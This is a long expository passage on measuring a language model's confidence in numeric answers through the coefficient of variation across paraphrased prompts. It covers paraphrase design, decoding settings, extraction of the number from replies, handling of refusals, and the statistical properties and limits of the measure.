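# Coefficient of variation across paraphrased prompts as a measure of a language model's confidence in a number

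## What the measure is and where it comes from

A language model can give different numbers for the same quantity when the wording of the question changes. The coefficient of variation (CV) across paraphrased prompts summarizes those differences in one figure, and researchers have used it as a rough measure of the model's confidence in the number.

Take the length of a river. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, put the question to their models in three wordings. One reads "How many kilometers long is the {entity} river?", with the river's name in place of {entity}. Another asks what the river's length is in km, and the last asks whether the model can provide that length. Each of these is a prompt template, a fixed wording with a slot for the thing asked about. Suppose that for some river the answers come back as 500, 1000 and 1500. (Lehmann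 and colleagues use these three figures to illustrate a wide spread; no real model produced them.)

The CV is the standard deviation of the answers divided by their mean (CV = σ / μ). Here the answers are 500, 1000 and 1500, so the mean is 1000. The squared distances from the mean are 250,000, 0 and 250,000, which average about 166,667. The standard deviation is the square root of that average, about 408, and 408 / 1000 gives a CV of about 0.41. This calculation divides the sum of squares by the number of answers, as does the formula in *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025), which applies the CV to evaluation scores over 11 repeated runs. With only three answers, the choice of divisor makes a noticeable difference, and dividing by one less than the number of answers, a common correction for small samples, would give a CV of 0.5.

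A CV of 0 means all the answers are identical. At 0.05, the standard deviation is 5% of the mean, which Lehmann and colleagues still count as a tight cluster. The mean and the standard deviation have the same unit, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. Converting the river answers from kilometres to metres would make them a thousand times larger but leave the CV at 0.41. The spread for a river can therefore be compared with the spread for a stadium or a chemical element.

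The CV also depends on how far apart the answers are, unlike a count of matching answers. For example, the sets 998, 1000, 1002 and 500, 1000, 1500 both contain no matching answers, but their CVs are 0.0016 and 0.41.

### How a model produces a number

A language model generates a number, such as the length of a river, one token at a time rather than looking it up in a table. A token is a piece of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes the probabilities again. Depending on how a model splits text, it may produce "1500" as one token or digit by digit.

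The rule for picking each token strongly affects how much the answers vary. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up in about three draws out of ten. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn, and nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability. Experimenters often try several of these methods. For example, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tests 30 paraphrases of each question under greedy decoding, two temperatures and two nucleus settings.

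A model can give different answers to the same prompt when its output is sampled randomly, as *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) points out. In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024) derive a confidence score from the distribution of these answers. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) compares resampling a single prompt with paraphrasing it, using three calls to the model for each method. The paraphrasing method uses the original wording and two handwritten rewordings that keep every numeral and unit the same.

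Lehmann and colleagues ran their models with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, so the differences among their three answers should come from the wording. In practice, greedy decoding does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. In *Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026), an experiment that asked models for the coefficients of causal equations, answers from three of the larger models still varied substantially over 25 runs at temperature zero, which is meant to amount to greedy decoding. The suspected cause was the providers' hardware or software, which the experimenters could not control. This is probably a smaller problem for researchers who run a downloaded model on their own machines, and they can easily check by asking each question twice.

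### Confidence, accuracy, calibration and ranking

Confidence here means how strongly a model's behaviour favours its answer. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, treat it as a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from proxies, such as token probabilities, the model's own statement of how sure it is, and how stable its answer is when the prompt is reworded. They add that these proxies may not all measure the same underlying belief.

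The CV does not measure accuracy, which is the distance between the answer and the truth. A model that puts a 1000 km river at 500 km in all three wordings has a CV of 0, but its answer is half the true length. The popular check of submitting one prompt several times has the same limitation. It measures the model's self-confidence, according to MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, and even the most impressive model might be confidently wrong.

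Calibration, one of two common tests of a confidence score, is agreement between the score, read as a probability, and the observed share of correct answers. If a model attaches 80% to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be right. The CV cannot be tested this way directly because it is not a probability. A low CV stands for high confidence, and the CV can exceed 1. Testing its calibration requires first converting it to a probability and deciding how close a number must be to the true value to count as correct.

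Ranking requires only that right answers tend to get better scores than wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose that two correct answers have CVs of 0.02 and 0.10, and two wrong answers have CVs of 0.05 and 0.40. The correct answer has the lower CV in three of the four possible correct-wrong pairs, all except 0.10 and 0.05, so the AUROC is 0.75.

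A confidence score can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. If a model got half its answers wrong, and gave 99% confidence for every correct answer and 98% for every wrong one, it would have an AUROC of 1 but terrible calibration.

### Why rewording should reveal doubt

The argument for the proxy is that a model should give the same number when a prompt is reworded if it has firmly stored the value, but different numbers if it is guessing. Bao and colleagues make the more general claim that a model that reliably solves a problem should give consistent answers however someone phrases it.

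Token probabilities could explain how this works under greedy decoding. Suppose a model is choosing the opening digits of a river's length. If one candidate has probability 0.90 and the rest share 0.10, a new wording would have to shift the probabilities a great deal to put another candidate on top. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, a slight shift is enough to change the top candidate, and the final number may change by hundreds of kilometres. On this account, the CV reflects how much the answer changes when paraphrasing shifts the probabilities slightly.

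The inference needs two assumptions. One is that the wordings are equivalent, so that a single number answers all of them. It is easy to write paraphrases that differ slightly in meaning. In their stadium templates, Lehmann and colleagues ask for the seating capacity, how many spectators the stadium can accommodate, and the total number of seats available. These are different quantities for a ground with standing areas, so a model with perfect knowledge could give different figures and have a CV above 0. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, call this problem "meaning drift" and criticise earlier paraphrase studies for not checking their rewordings rigorously enough to exclude it.

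The other assumption is that the answer changes because the model lacks the knowledge to settle on a firm value, and not because the new wording affected it. This assumption is harder to defend. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that variation across equivalent formulations may indicate either uncertainty or sensitivity to presentation.

Faghih and colleagues offer evidence for the second possibility. They screened their paraphrases for equivalence, used deterministic decoding, and tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the questions correctly in their original wording, but only 25.0% correctly in every wording. Models often got a question right in at least one wording and wrong in others. Faghih and colleagues argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when there are many possible answers, and conclude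 that the models had the knowledge but retrieved it inconsistently. The argument is weaker for quantities such as populations or heights, where a round guess can be close enough to the truth to pass as correct. Still, if their conclusion holds even some of the time, a high CV will sometimes flag a number that the model has stored.

*The Wording Effect* (2026) groups correct answers by the model's confidence and counts how many become wrong after a rephrasing that preserves the meaning. Rephrasing made 38.1% of the low-confidence answers wrong, compared with 18.5% of the high-confidence answers. Low confidence and instability therefore go together, as the proxy requires, but high confidence didn't guarantee a stable answer. The test used benchmark problems rather than recalled quantities, so the percentages may well differ for numbers.

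Individual cases can be hard to classify. Bao and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), solved a multiple-choice problem about complex numbers. They then presented the problem in seven other ways, for instance as a dialogue, with the options in a table, or in Chinese. The model gave the correct option twice, the same wrong option three times, and no readable answer twice. Three quarters of a reference group of models had failed the problem, so the first answer may have been shaky and the changes may have exposed that. But the model may equally have known the solution and been confused by the layout, and the spread of answers alone cannot show which explanation is right.

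### Where the measure comes from

The idea of estimating confidence from several prompts predates the use of the CV. In *Strength in Numbers*, Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze (2023) used the diversity of a model's responses to multiple-choice questions across diverse prompts as a proxy for its confidence. Counting agreements makes sense when there are only a few options, but open numeric answers need a measure of how far apart they are, and the CV is a simple one.

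The use of the coefficient of variation as a proxy for a model's confidence in a number comes from a paper by Hans Hergen Lehmann, Jae Hee Lee and Stefan Wermter of the University of Hamburg and Steven Schockaert of Cardiff University. They released it in October 2025 and presented it in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in Rabat. They used the measure in a study of how models compare two things, as in "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" The study tested whether a model relies on the numbers it would give if asked for them directly or on surface cues, namely the popularity of each entity, the order in which the question names the two, and how closely a name is associated with words such as "longest".

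They drew the true values from Wikidata, a public database, for ten attributes:

- the atomic number of chemical elements
- the height of buildings
- the population of cities
- the population of countries
- the elevation of mountains
- the Scoville heat rating of peppers
- the social media followers of well-known people
- the length of rivers
- the seating capacity of stadiums
- the enrolment of universities

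Most of these lists have about 1000 entries, but the list of countries has 196, the list of elements 118 and the list of peppers 45. The ten models were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and ranged from about 1 billion (1B) to 32 billion parameters: Llama3 at 1B and 8B, OLMo2 at 1B, 7B and 32B, Qwen3 at 1.7B, 8B and 32B, and Mistral at 7B and 24B.

For each entity they asked for the number in three templates. To decide which of the three answers should represent the model in a comparison, they did not use the CV. They took the answer with the lowest perplexity, the one whose tokens the model itself had found most probable, and called it the model's most confident estimate. The CV entered later, when they separated the comparisons in which a model had followed its own numbers from those in which it had followed the surface cues, and looked for what distinguished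 the two groups. They tried five properties: the true value, the model's value, the error of that value, the popularity of the entity, and the CV across the three templates, which they describe as "a proxy for the model's confidence" in the number. (The CV tended to be higher where the models had followed the surface cues.)

In the main text, Lehmann and colleagues interpret a high CV as a sign that the model doubts its number. In their appendix, they interpret the same CVs as evidence of prompt sensitivity, the tendency of an output to change with the wording when the meaning stays the same. Smaller models tend to have higher CVs, so they rank as more sensitive. Both interpretations are reasonable, but it is impossible to distinguish between them using three greedy answers per entity.

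## Writing the paraphrases and collecting the numbers

### Choosing the number to ask for

Before writing any paraphrases, a researcher has to decide exactly which number to ask for, including its unit, date and scope. The population of Paris, for instance, is about 2 million for the city proper and more than 10 million for the metropolitan area. If the prompts don't specify the area, a model could answer some paraphrases with the first figure and others with the second, and the CV would be high even if the model had high confidence in both.

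The templates that Lehmann and colleagues published show how to guard against this. All three country templates specify the year 2023, and all three city templates include the metropolitan area. Some ambiguity remains, because the city templates name no year and a metropolitan area's boundary can be drawn in more than one way. But the ambiguity is the same in every wording, so a change of wording is less likely to change how the model interprets the question.

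The reference value should have the same scope as the question. Lehmann and colleagues, for example, list Palermo's population as about 674,000, which looks like the figure for the city proper, since the metropolitan area has more than a million people. A mismatch does not affect the CV, but it makes a correct answer look wrong when testing whether the CV predicts error.

Some quantities have no single value. The heat of a pepper varies from plant to plant, so reference works usually give its Scoville rating as a range, and a model with accurate information may do the same.

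### Differences that change the meaning

The templates for chemical elements are probably the best of the ten sets. Two of them ask for the atomic number and the other asks how many protons the element has. An element's atomic number is by definition the number of protons in each of its atoms, so the answer must be the same although the key words are different. A model that has memorised "niobium, 41" without connecting it to protons may well fail the proton question. (The stadium templates, with their mix of seats and spectators, are weaker.)

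Small omissions in wording can also affect the CV. One country template requests the population of "the country {entity}", while the other two give only the name. This makes no difference for France. For Georgia, a model might answer 3.7 million when the prompt specifies a country, but 11 million, the population of the US state, when it doesn't. The answers 3.7, 11 and 11 million have a CV of about 0.40, although each is correct for either the country or the state.

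One of the three templates for social media followers opens with "Do not list multiple platforms!" and then asks for the number of followers across platforms. The other two only ask for the total over all platforms. The instruction was presumably meant to stop models from listing a separate figure for each platform, but a model could also read it as asking for followers on only one platform. That reading would halve the answer for someone with 5 million followers on one platform and 5 million across the others.

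Such an instruction is safer in the system prompt, a standing message that precedes every question, because every wording then gets the same one. Lehmann and colleagues already use a system prompt to ask for short answers with no extra information.

### Hand-written and machine-made paraphrases

Writing templates by hand is practical when the same question applies to many things. Three good wordings of a question about a river's length will work for a thousand rivers, so it is worth taking an hour to write them. Machine paraphrasing makes more sense when every question is different.

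In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimate a model's confidence by changing its input slightly and comparing the outputs. They asked ChatGPT to suggest several paraphrases at once and to keep each one a question. They also tested changes that left the question's wording alone. They added "dummy tokens", such as a line break, an ellipsis or an extra question mark, before or after the question, and they replaced the system message, for example changing "You are a helpful assistant" to "You are a friendly assistant". They varied the temperature as well.

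Dummy tokens and new system messages are useful as a control. If an extra line break changes the model's estimate of a river's length from 1000 km to 1400 km, the cause cannot be a difference in meaning. But the key words stay the same, so these changes don't test whether the model can reach the number from different ones.

Paraphrases do test this, but they can change the question. One of Gao and colleagues' examples asks whether Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Two of the machine-generated paraphrases ask whether this is "likely" or "possible". Jay-Z is much older, so the answer is yes for every version, but many things are possible without being likely. Numeric questions can also change meaning when reworded. "How many spectators can the stadium hold?" asks for a maximum, whereas "Roughly how many spectators does it hold?" invites a round number.

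### How different the wordings should be

Near-identical wordings reveal little, and very different ones may ask for something else. Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, derive a result that makes the trade-off precise in a simplified setting. They treat a question as a point x₀ in space and the model as a function f that assigns a number to every point. Equivalent questions are the points for which the true answer is the same. If someone moves the question randomly in directions that leave the true answer unchanged, with a small typical step size σ, then

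variance of the model's answers ≈ σ² × ‖∇f(x₀)‖² × sin²θ

Here ‖∇f(x₀)‖ is how steeply the model's answer changes around the question, and θ is the angle between the directions in which the model's answer and the true answer change fastest. If the two directions coincide, sin θ is 0 and rewording has almost no effect. The answers scatter more as the directions diverge.

The formula also contains σ², so halving the size of the changes to the prompt halves the standard deviation of the answers. Very mild paraphrases will therefore give a low CV even if the model knows little about the subject, so CVs from different sets of templates are not directly comparable. A CV of 0.05 is much more reassuring if the wordings differed widely. However, if a paraphrase isn't equivalent to the original question, the true answer changes too, and the formula no longer applies.

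Song and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts are not points in a smooth space, and it is hard to reword a question without changing what it asks. Their method begins by replacing a keyword with a synonym, a broader term or a narrower term, or by deleting it. Deleting "metropolitan" from a question about a city's population could change the answer by millions. Song and colleagues weight paraphrases by their similarity to one another, and Gao and colleagues weight them by similarity to the original. This reduces the influence of bad paraphrases, but it also favours the wordings that test the model least.

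Strong models may need wordings that differ more from the original question. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked 20 factual questions neutrally and with irrelevant additions, such as praise or blame for the model, and reports that every frontier model kept to a single position on at least 17 of them. If most of the CVs are 0, they can't rank the answers by confidence.

### Checking that the wordings are equivalent

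Unchecked machine paraphrases are often wrong. Annotators for *State of What Art?* (2024) judged machine paraphrases of the instructions for two benchmarks and found 90% correct for one and about 84% for the other. At those rates, if errors are independent, a set of three has a 27% or 41% chance of containing at least one wrong paraphrase. The risk is probably lower for questions such as "How long is this river?", which are simpler than benchmark instructions.

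It helps to give the paraphrasing model strict rules. The rules in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) suit numeric questions well. They require the model to keep every number, ask for the same final quantity, and not add or remove constraints, entities or units. A program then compares the numbers in the paraphrase with those in the original and requests a new paraphrase if they differ. This check would catch a paraphrase that dropped the year 2023, but not one that dropped the metropolitan area. The prompt in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also bans negations, which can easily reverse the meaning by accident.

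Another common check is a similarity score computed from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The prompts in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had an average similarity of 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. Human annotators also rated whether pairs of the same prompts set the same task, and their average rating was 76 out of 100. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the human rating is more relevant because paraphrases need to set the same task. "How many seats?" and "How many spectators?" would presumably also get a high similarity score, even though they are about different quantities.

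Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, had people check 4,452 machine paraphrases and then tried to reproduce their judgements with automatic filters. The filters had an F1 score of 91 on paraphrases that made a sentence more formal, but only 54 on those that switched between active and passive. (F1 combines the share of accepted paraphrases that are good with the share of good ones accepted, and 100 is perfect.) The annotators agreed poorly about synonyms. But most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural, which matters less when the aim is to ask for the same number.

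When no paraphrase passed the filters, Chataigner and colleagues kept the original sentence. That is reasonable in a study of accuracy, but it would distort a CV, because under greedy decoding a duplicate prompt should return the same number, which makes the model look more consistent than it is. It is better to leave the slot empty and write another paraphrase.

The most useful check on a numeric template is whether one number would answer every wording, which someone who knows the subject can judge quickly. They should try awkward cases, such as a stadium with standing areas or a country that shares its name with a US state, as well as ordinary ones.

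### Running the prompts

Each wording should go to the model in a fresh context, with no earlier questions or answers. If all three go into one conversation, the model can repeat its first answer, which pushes the CV towards 0. Memory features that carry information between conversations can have the same effect, so the researcher should turn them off.

Web search changes what the CV measures. Three wordings may lead the model to three web pages with different figures, so the spread reflects disagreement among sources. They may also lead it to the same page and give a CV of 0 for a number that the model has never stored. The CV then measures how stable the search assistant's answers are, which its users may want to know, but not the model's confidence in its own knowledge.

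Greedy decoding usually needs only one call per template, but random sampling needs several, because a single call can't separate the effect of the wording from chance. The other settings should stay fixed. Lehmann and colleagues ran their models with more than 10 billion parameters at 8-bit numerical precision and the rest at 16-bit, which does not affect comparisons within a model but could slightly affect those between large and small models.

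Many newer commercial models don't offer greedy decoding. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature and nucleus settings. An old script that requests temperature zero could run without an error and return randomly sampled answers. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, lists a similar restriction for most of the company's reasoning models, although GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when reasoning is set to "none".

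Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI lets users choose how much reasoning a model does, from "none" to "max" on some models. This setting should be the same for every wording, because reasoning can change the number. When Lehmann and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason about which of two things was larger, the numbers in the reasoning sometimes differed from those the models gave when asked directly. Some were closer to the truth, but many were inaccurate. In other cases the reasoning hit its 1024-token limit before the model answered.

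### Extracting the number

Models often answer in sentences, so a program has to find the number. Errors at this stage can look exactly like doubt. Suppose that a model gives the length of a river as 1000 km in reply to two wordings and as 621 miles, the same distance, in reply to the other. If the program misses the unit, it records 1000, 1000 and 621. The mean is about 874, the standard deviation is about 179, and the CV is 0.20 for a model that gave the same length three times. Other slips do more damage:

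| What the program gets wrong in one of three identical answers | Example | CV |
|---|---|---|
| Reads miles as kilometres | 1000, 1000, 621 | 0.20 |
| Reads feet as metres | 300, 300, 984 | 0.61 |
| Takes the year instead of the population | 674,000, 674,000, 2023 | 0.70 |
| Drops the "k" from "60k" | 60,000, 60,000, 60 | 0.71 |

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Flaw or Artifact?* that crude scoring can greatly exaggerate prompt sensitivity. They tested models with 12 prompt templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When they scored Gemma-2 by the probability it assigned to each option, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates. When another language model judged its written answers, the standard deviation was 0.005. But on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based program that recognised equivalent expressions gave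 results about as stable as the judge's, so fixed rules can work well if they allow for the different forms an answer can take.

Lehmann and colleagues extract the numbers with fixed rules. Their program finds all the numbers in a reply, converts them to the unit in the prompt, and expands "k" and "million". It treats a number without a unit as being in the expected unit. If the reply has no number, the program marks it as unknown. If the reply has several, the program takes the one closest to the true value, because models sometimes also mentioned a year ("In 2023, XY had a population of...") or gave the same quantity in several units.

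Choosing the closest number solves that problem, but it uses the answer key. Suppose a river is 1000 km long and the replies are "between 700 and 1000 km", "1000 km" and "1000 or 1400 km, depending on the source". The program records 1000 each time, so the CV and the error are both 0. Taking the midpoint of each reply with two numbers would give 850, 1000 and 1200, with a CV of 0.14. Choosing the closest number therefore makes an uncertain model look both certain and accurate. This is a serious problem for testing whether a low CV goes with a low error, because the true value helps determine both.

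The rule also depends on the key being correct. Lehmann and colleagues' examples list Yemen with about 2.8 million inhabitants, less than a tenth of its actual population. This may only be a misprint. But if the key contained that value and a model replied "In 2023, Yemen had a population of 34 million", the program would choose 2023 because it is closer to 2.8 million than 34 million is.

Most importantly, no one can apply the rule when the true value is unknown, and that is when a measure of confidence is most useful. The following rules need no answer key:

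- Ask for one number in a named unit, and put this instruction in the system prompt or in every template.
- Take the number attached to the requested unit or noun, such as "km" or "inhabitants". Ignore a year that merely repeats the one in the prompt.
- Replace a range with its midpoint and record its width separately, since a wide range is itself a sign of doubt.
- If two candidates remain, mark the reply as ambiguous. A person or a second model can then pick out the final answer without seeing the true value.
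- With a reasoning model, read only the final answer, because the reasoning may contain many other numbers.

The researcher should set these rules before looking at the CVs. The researcher should also check a sample of replies by hand, especially replies to the questions with the highest CVs, where extraction errors are likely to be concentrated.

### Recording refusals and other failures

Some replies contain no usable number. Lehmann and colleagues describe such failures as rare, and seven of their ten models failed on fewer than 1% of numeric prompts on average. Llama3 8B failed most often, averaging 11.4% across the ten lists and reaching 47.6% on the worst. The much smaller Llama3 1B averaged only 3.7%, so a high failure rate does not necessarily mean a model is weak. OLMo2 32B averaged 2.0% but reached 18.0% on one list, so it is worth reporting failures separately for each attribute.

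These rates combine failures by the model with failures by the parsing program, so a log should record them separately. A refusal such as "I don't have that information" may be a sign of doubt. A reply cut off by a token limit gives little evidence about the model's knowledge, and failure to read a number in a reply is a fault in the program.

Dropping the failures can be misleading. If a model answers 1000 km to two wordings and declines to answer a third, the remaining two numbers have a CV of 0, as if the model had answered 1000 km every time. Lehmann and colleagues avoid this by entering a missing answer as 0 when another wording produced a number, which raises the CV sharply. Bao and colleagues measure agreement by counting matching pairs, and they never count a missing answer as a match. In their complex-numbers example, where two of the seven replies were unreadable, only 4 of the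 21 possible pairs match, one pair of correct answers and three pairs of wrong ones.

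## Computing the coefficient and choosing a substitute where it fails

### The population and sample formulas

The CV has two versions, which differ in the divisor of the standard deviation. If the n answers are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and their mean is x̄, the two formulas are

population CV = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / n) / x̄

sample CV = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)) / x̄

For the answers 500, 1000 and 1500, the CV is 0.41 with the population standard deviation and 0.50 with the sample standard deviation. Lehmann and colleagues define the CV only as σ/μ, but they give these three answers as an example of a CV of 0.4, which fits the population formula.

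The population formula measures the spread of the answers the researcher has. The sample formula uses those answers to estimate the spread across all the wordings the researcher might have used. This is closer to the purpose of a confidence measure, which should apply beyond the three wordings tested.

For a fixed number of answers, the choice between dividing by n and n − 1 in the standard deviation doesn't affect the ranking. The sample CV, which uses n − 1, is always √(n/(n − 1)) times the population CV, or 1.22 times for three answers and 1.05 times for ten. The choice matters when comparing two studies or borrowing a cut-off. By default, the Python library NumPy divides by n, while pandas divides by n − 1. A researcher who flags every CV above 0.45 would flag the answers 500, 1000 and 1500 with pandas but not with NumPy.

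### The highest possible value

If no answer is negative, the population CV cannot exceed √(n − 1). To see why, start from the fact that the variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The sum of the squares is at most the square of the sum, because squaring the sum adds cross products such as 2x₁x₂, and none of these is negative. The sum is nx̄, so

variance = Σxᵢ²/n − x̄² ≤ (nx̄)²/n − x̄² = (n − 1)x̄²

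Taking the square root and dividing by x̄ gives CV ≤ √(n − 1), which is 1.41 for three answers and 3 for ten. A set of answers reaches this limit when all but one of them are zero, as Santos and Dias (2021) point out in *Note on the coefficient of variation properties*. The sample formula raises the limit to √n, or 1.73 for three answers.

A CV of 1.4 is about as high as three answers can produce, but less than half the maximum for ten. Santos and Dias discuss Stuart Dodd's 1952 proposal to divide the CV by √(n − 1) so that it always lies between 0 and 1. For the answers 500, 1000 and 1500, this reduces the population CV from 0.41 to 0.29. If there were six wordings and each of those answers appeared twice, the CV would still be 0.41, but Dodd's version would fall to 0.18. The corrected value shows how close the CV is to its maximum. It is not a probability, and it is a poor way to compare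 a study that used three templates with one that used six.

### Setting missing answers to zero

Lehmann and colleagues enter a missing answer as 0, which imposes a penalty that depends on how many answers are missing. If k of the n answers are missing and the rest are identical, the population CV is √(k/(n − k)). Two answers of 1000 km and one refusal give √(1/2), or 0.71. One answer and two refusals give √2, or 1.41, the maximum for three responses. If all three answers are missing, the mean is 0 and the CV is undefined.

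Counting a refusal as zero penalizes it severely. A model that answers 1000 km twice and declines once has a higher CV than one that answers 500, 1000 and 1500 km, even though only the second model has contradicted itself. The penalty shrinks as the number of templates grows, so nine identical answers and one refusal give a CV of only 0.33.

The resulting CV is hard to interpret because either a refusal or real disagreement could have produced it. Answers of 300, 650 and 1850 km, for example, also have a CV of 0.71. Llama3 8B failed on nearly half the numeric prompts in its worst list, so many of its CVs may reflect missing answers more than differences between numbers.

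Zero can also be a correct answer. A bell pepper has a Scoville rating of 0, so a correct answer looks the same in the data as a refusal.

It is better to report both the share of wordings that produced a number and the CV of those numbers. Two identical answers and a refusal would then be reported as "2 of 3 answered, CV 0". If only one wording produced a number, the researcher should leave the CV blank, because the population formula would return 0 even though no spread was measured. For tests that need a single score per question, one option is to rank every question with a refusal below those without one, then check whether the result changes when the questions with refusals are left out.

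### How precise a CV from three answers is

If a model's answers across all reasonable wordings are roughly normally distributed with a CV of 0.10, the CV calculated from only three of those answers may be far from 0.10.

The size of the error follows from a standard result, which *Robust analogs to the Coefficient of Variation* (Arachchige, Prendergast and Staudte, 2019) also uses. If s is the sample standard deviation and σ the true one, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of n − 1 squared, independent standard normal variables. There are n − 1 rather than n because the deviations from the sample mean add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others.

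With three answers there are two degrees of freedom, and the probability of exceeding a value q is simply e^(−q/2). Setting this to 0.975 and then to 0.025 gives q = 0.0506 and q = 7.38. In 95% of cases, therefore,

0.0506 ≤ 2s²/σ² ≤ 7.38, so 0.16 ≤ s/σ ≤ 1.92

The mean of the three answers will usually be within about 12% of the true mean, so dividing the standard deviation by it changes the range only a little. Multiplying the limits by the true CV of 0.10 gives a sample CV between about 0.02 and 0.19. With ten answers there are nine degrees of freedom, the chi-square limits are 2.70 and 19.02, and the range narrows to about 0.055 to 0.145.

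Researchers know the sample CV and want the true one. Dividing the sample CV by the same factors gives an interval for the true CV, a method that Arachchige and colleagues include in their comparison. For a sample CV of 0.10, the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.63 with three answers and from 0.07 to 0.18 with ten. This method is listed as "naive" on RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language, alongside better approximations. One of them, McKay's, generally requires at least ten answers and a CV below 0.33, so it is unsuitable for three answers.

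The imprecision affects rankings too. If two rivers have true CVs of 0.05 and 0.10, the river with the lower true CV will have the higher sample CV 20% of the time with three answers for each river, and about 2.5% of the time with ten.

The CV is much more reliable when averaged over many questions, because most of the noise cancels out. Lehmann and colleagues used it this way, to contrast large groups of comparisons. Using a CV from three answers to decide whether to trust a particular river's length would be much riskier.

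These calculations are only a rough guide for language models. Models tend to give round numbers and often repeat the same one, which would almost never happen if the answers were normally distributed. Researchers also choose the templates by hand rather than drawing them at random, and the answers to three similar wordings may hold less information than three independent answers would.

### Small-sample bias

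The sample CV also tends to be too low on average. For three normally distributed answers, the average sample standard deviation is only 0.89 times the true one. *Coefficient of Variation*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, gives a correction for normal data that multiplies the sample CV by 1 + 1/(4n), which adds 8% for three answers and 2.5% for ten. The R function cv_versatile instead uses a longer formula, given in its manual page, also titled *Coefficient of Variation*. For ten answers with a sample CV of 0.10, NIST's correction raises the CV to 0.1025, while the R function lowers it to 0.098.

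The bias is worse when answers are positively skewed, meaning that they have a long tail of high values. Breunig (2001), in *An almost unbiased estimator of the coefficient of variation*, studied the squared CV as a measure of income inequality and derived an approximation:

bias of the squared CV ≈ CV³(3CV − 2γ)/n

Here γ is the skewness, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution. The bias is negative whenever γ is more than 1.5 times the CV, as it is for every lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed). If the answers are lognormal with a true CV of 0.5, γ is 1.625, and the squared CV estimated from ten answers will be too low by about 0.022 on average, or 9% of its true value of 0.25.

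Breunig corrects for this by estimating the skewness from the data, but three or ten answers are far too few to do that well. For a single question, the bias is small compared with the random error. It matters more when results are averaged over, say, a thousand rivers, because averaging reduces the random error but not the bias. Comparisons between two models should therefore use the same number of answers per question.

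### Where dividing by the mean fails

Dividing by the mean makes sense only if zero means "none" of the quantity. NIST recommends the CV only for such data, called ratio-scale data. Celsius temperatures are the usual example of data that don't qualify. If a model gives a city's average annual temperature as 9, 10 and 11 °C, the CV is 0.08. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 48.2, 50 and 51.8 °F, and the CV is 0.03.

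Converting to kelvin makes the zero meaningful but doesn't make the CV useful, because a temperature's distance from absolute zero has no bearing on how well a model knows a city's climate. Answers of 0, 10 and 20 °C describe very different climates, but their CV in kelvin is 0.03, which Lehmann and colleagues would count as a tight cluster.

The CV can also mislead when some answers are negative. Answers of −2, 0 and 1 °C have a mean of −0.33 and a CV of −3.74, so a program that sorts questions from the lowest CV to the highest would put this one first, as the answer with the most confidence. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Coefficient of variation*, which traces the definition to Karl Pearson in 1895, requires a positive mean. Kvålseth (2017), in *Coefficient of variation*, lists data with mixed signs among the measure's weaknesses. Even when the mean is positive, if it is only slightly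 above zero, a tiny change in one answer can double the CV.

Calendar years have the reverse problem, because the mean is so large that the CV is always low. If a model dates a building to 1900, 1950 and 2000, the answers span a century but their CV is 0.02. If it were asked in 2026 how old the building is, the equivalent answers would be 126, 76 and 26 years, with a CV of 0.54, even though the model's doubt is the same. Santos and Dias prove that adding a constant to every value changes the CV.

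Percentages are limited to between 0 and 100. Suppose a model puts a country's literacy rate at 95%, 97% and 99%. The CV is 0.017, but if the same answers are given as illiteracy rates of 5%, 3% and 1%, it is 0.54. For scales with two limits, *Short Note* (2017) proposes a different denominator, the square root of the product of the mean's distances from the limits. The mean literacy rate is 97 points from 0 and 3 points from 100, so the denominator is √(97 × 3), or 17.1. The standard deviation is 1.63, which gives a ratio of 0.096 for both literacy and illiteracy.

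Small whole numbers can also distort the CV. Answers of 1, 1 and 2 for the atomic number of hydrogen have a CV of 0.35, while 92, 92 and 93 for uranium have a CV of 0.005. In both cases, one wording produced an answer that was too high by one, which is the atomic number of a different element.

### One answer wrong by a factor of ten

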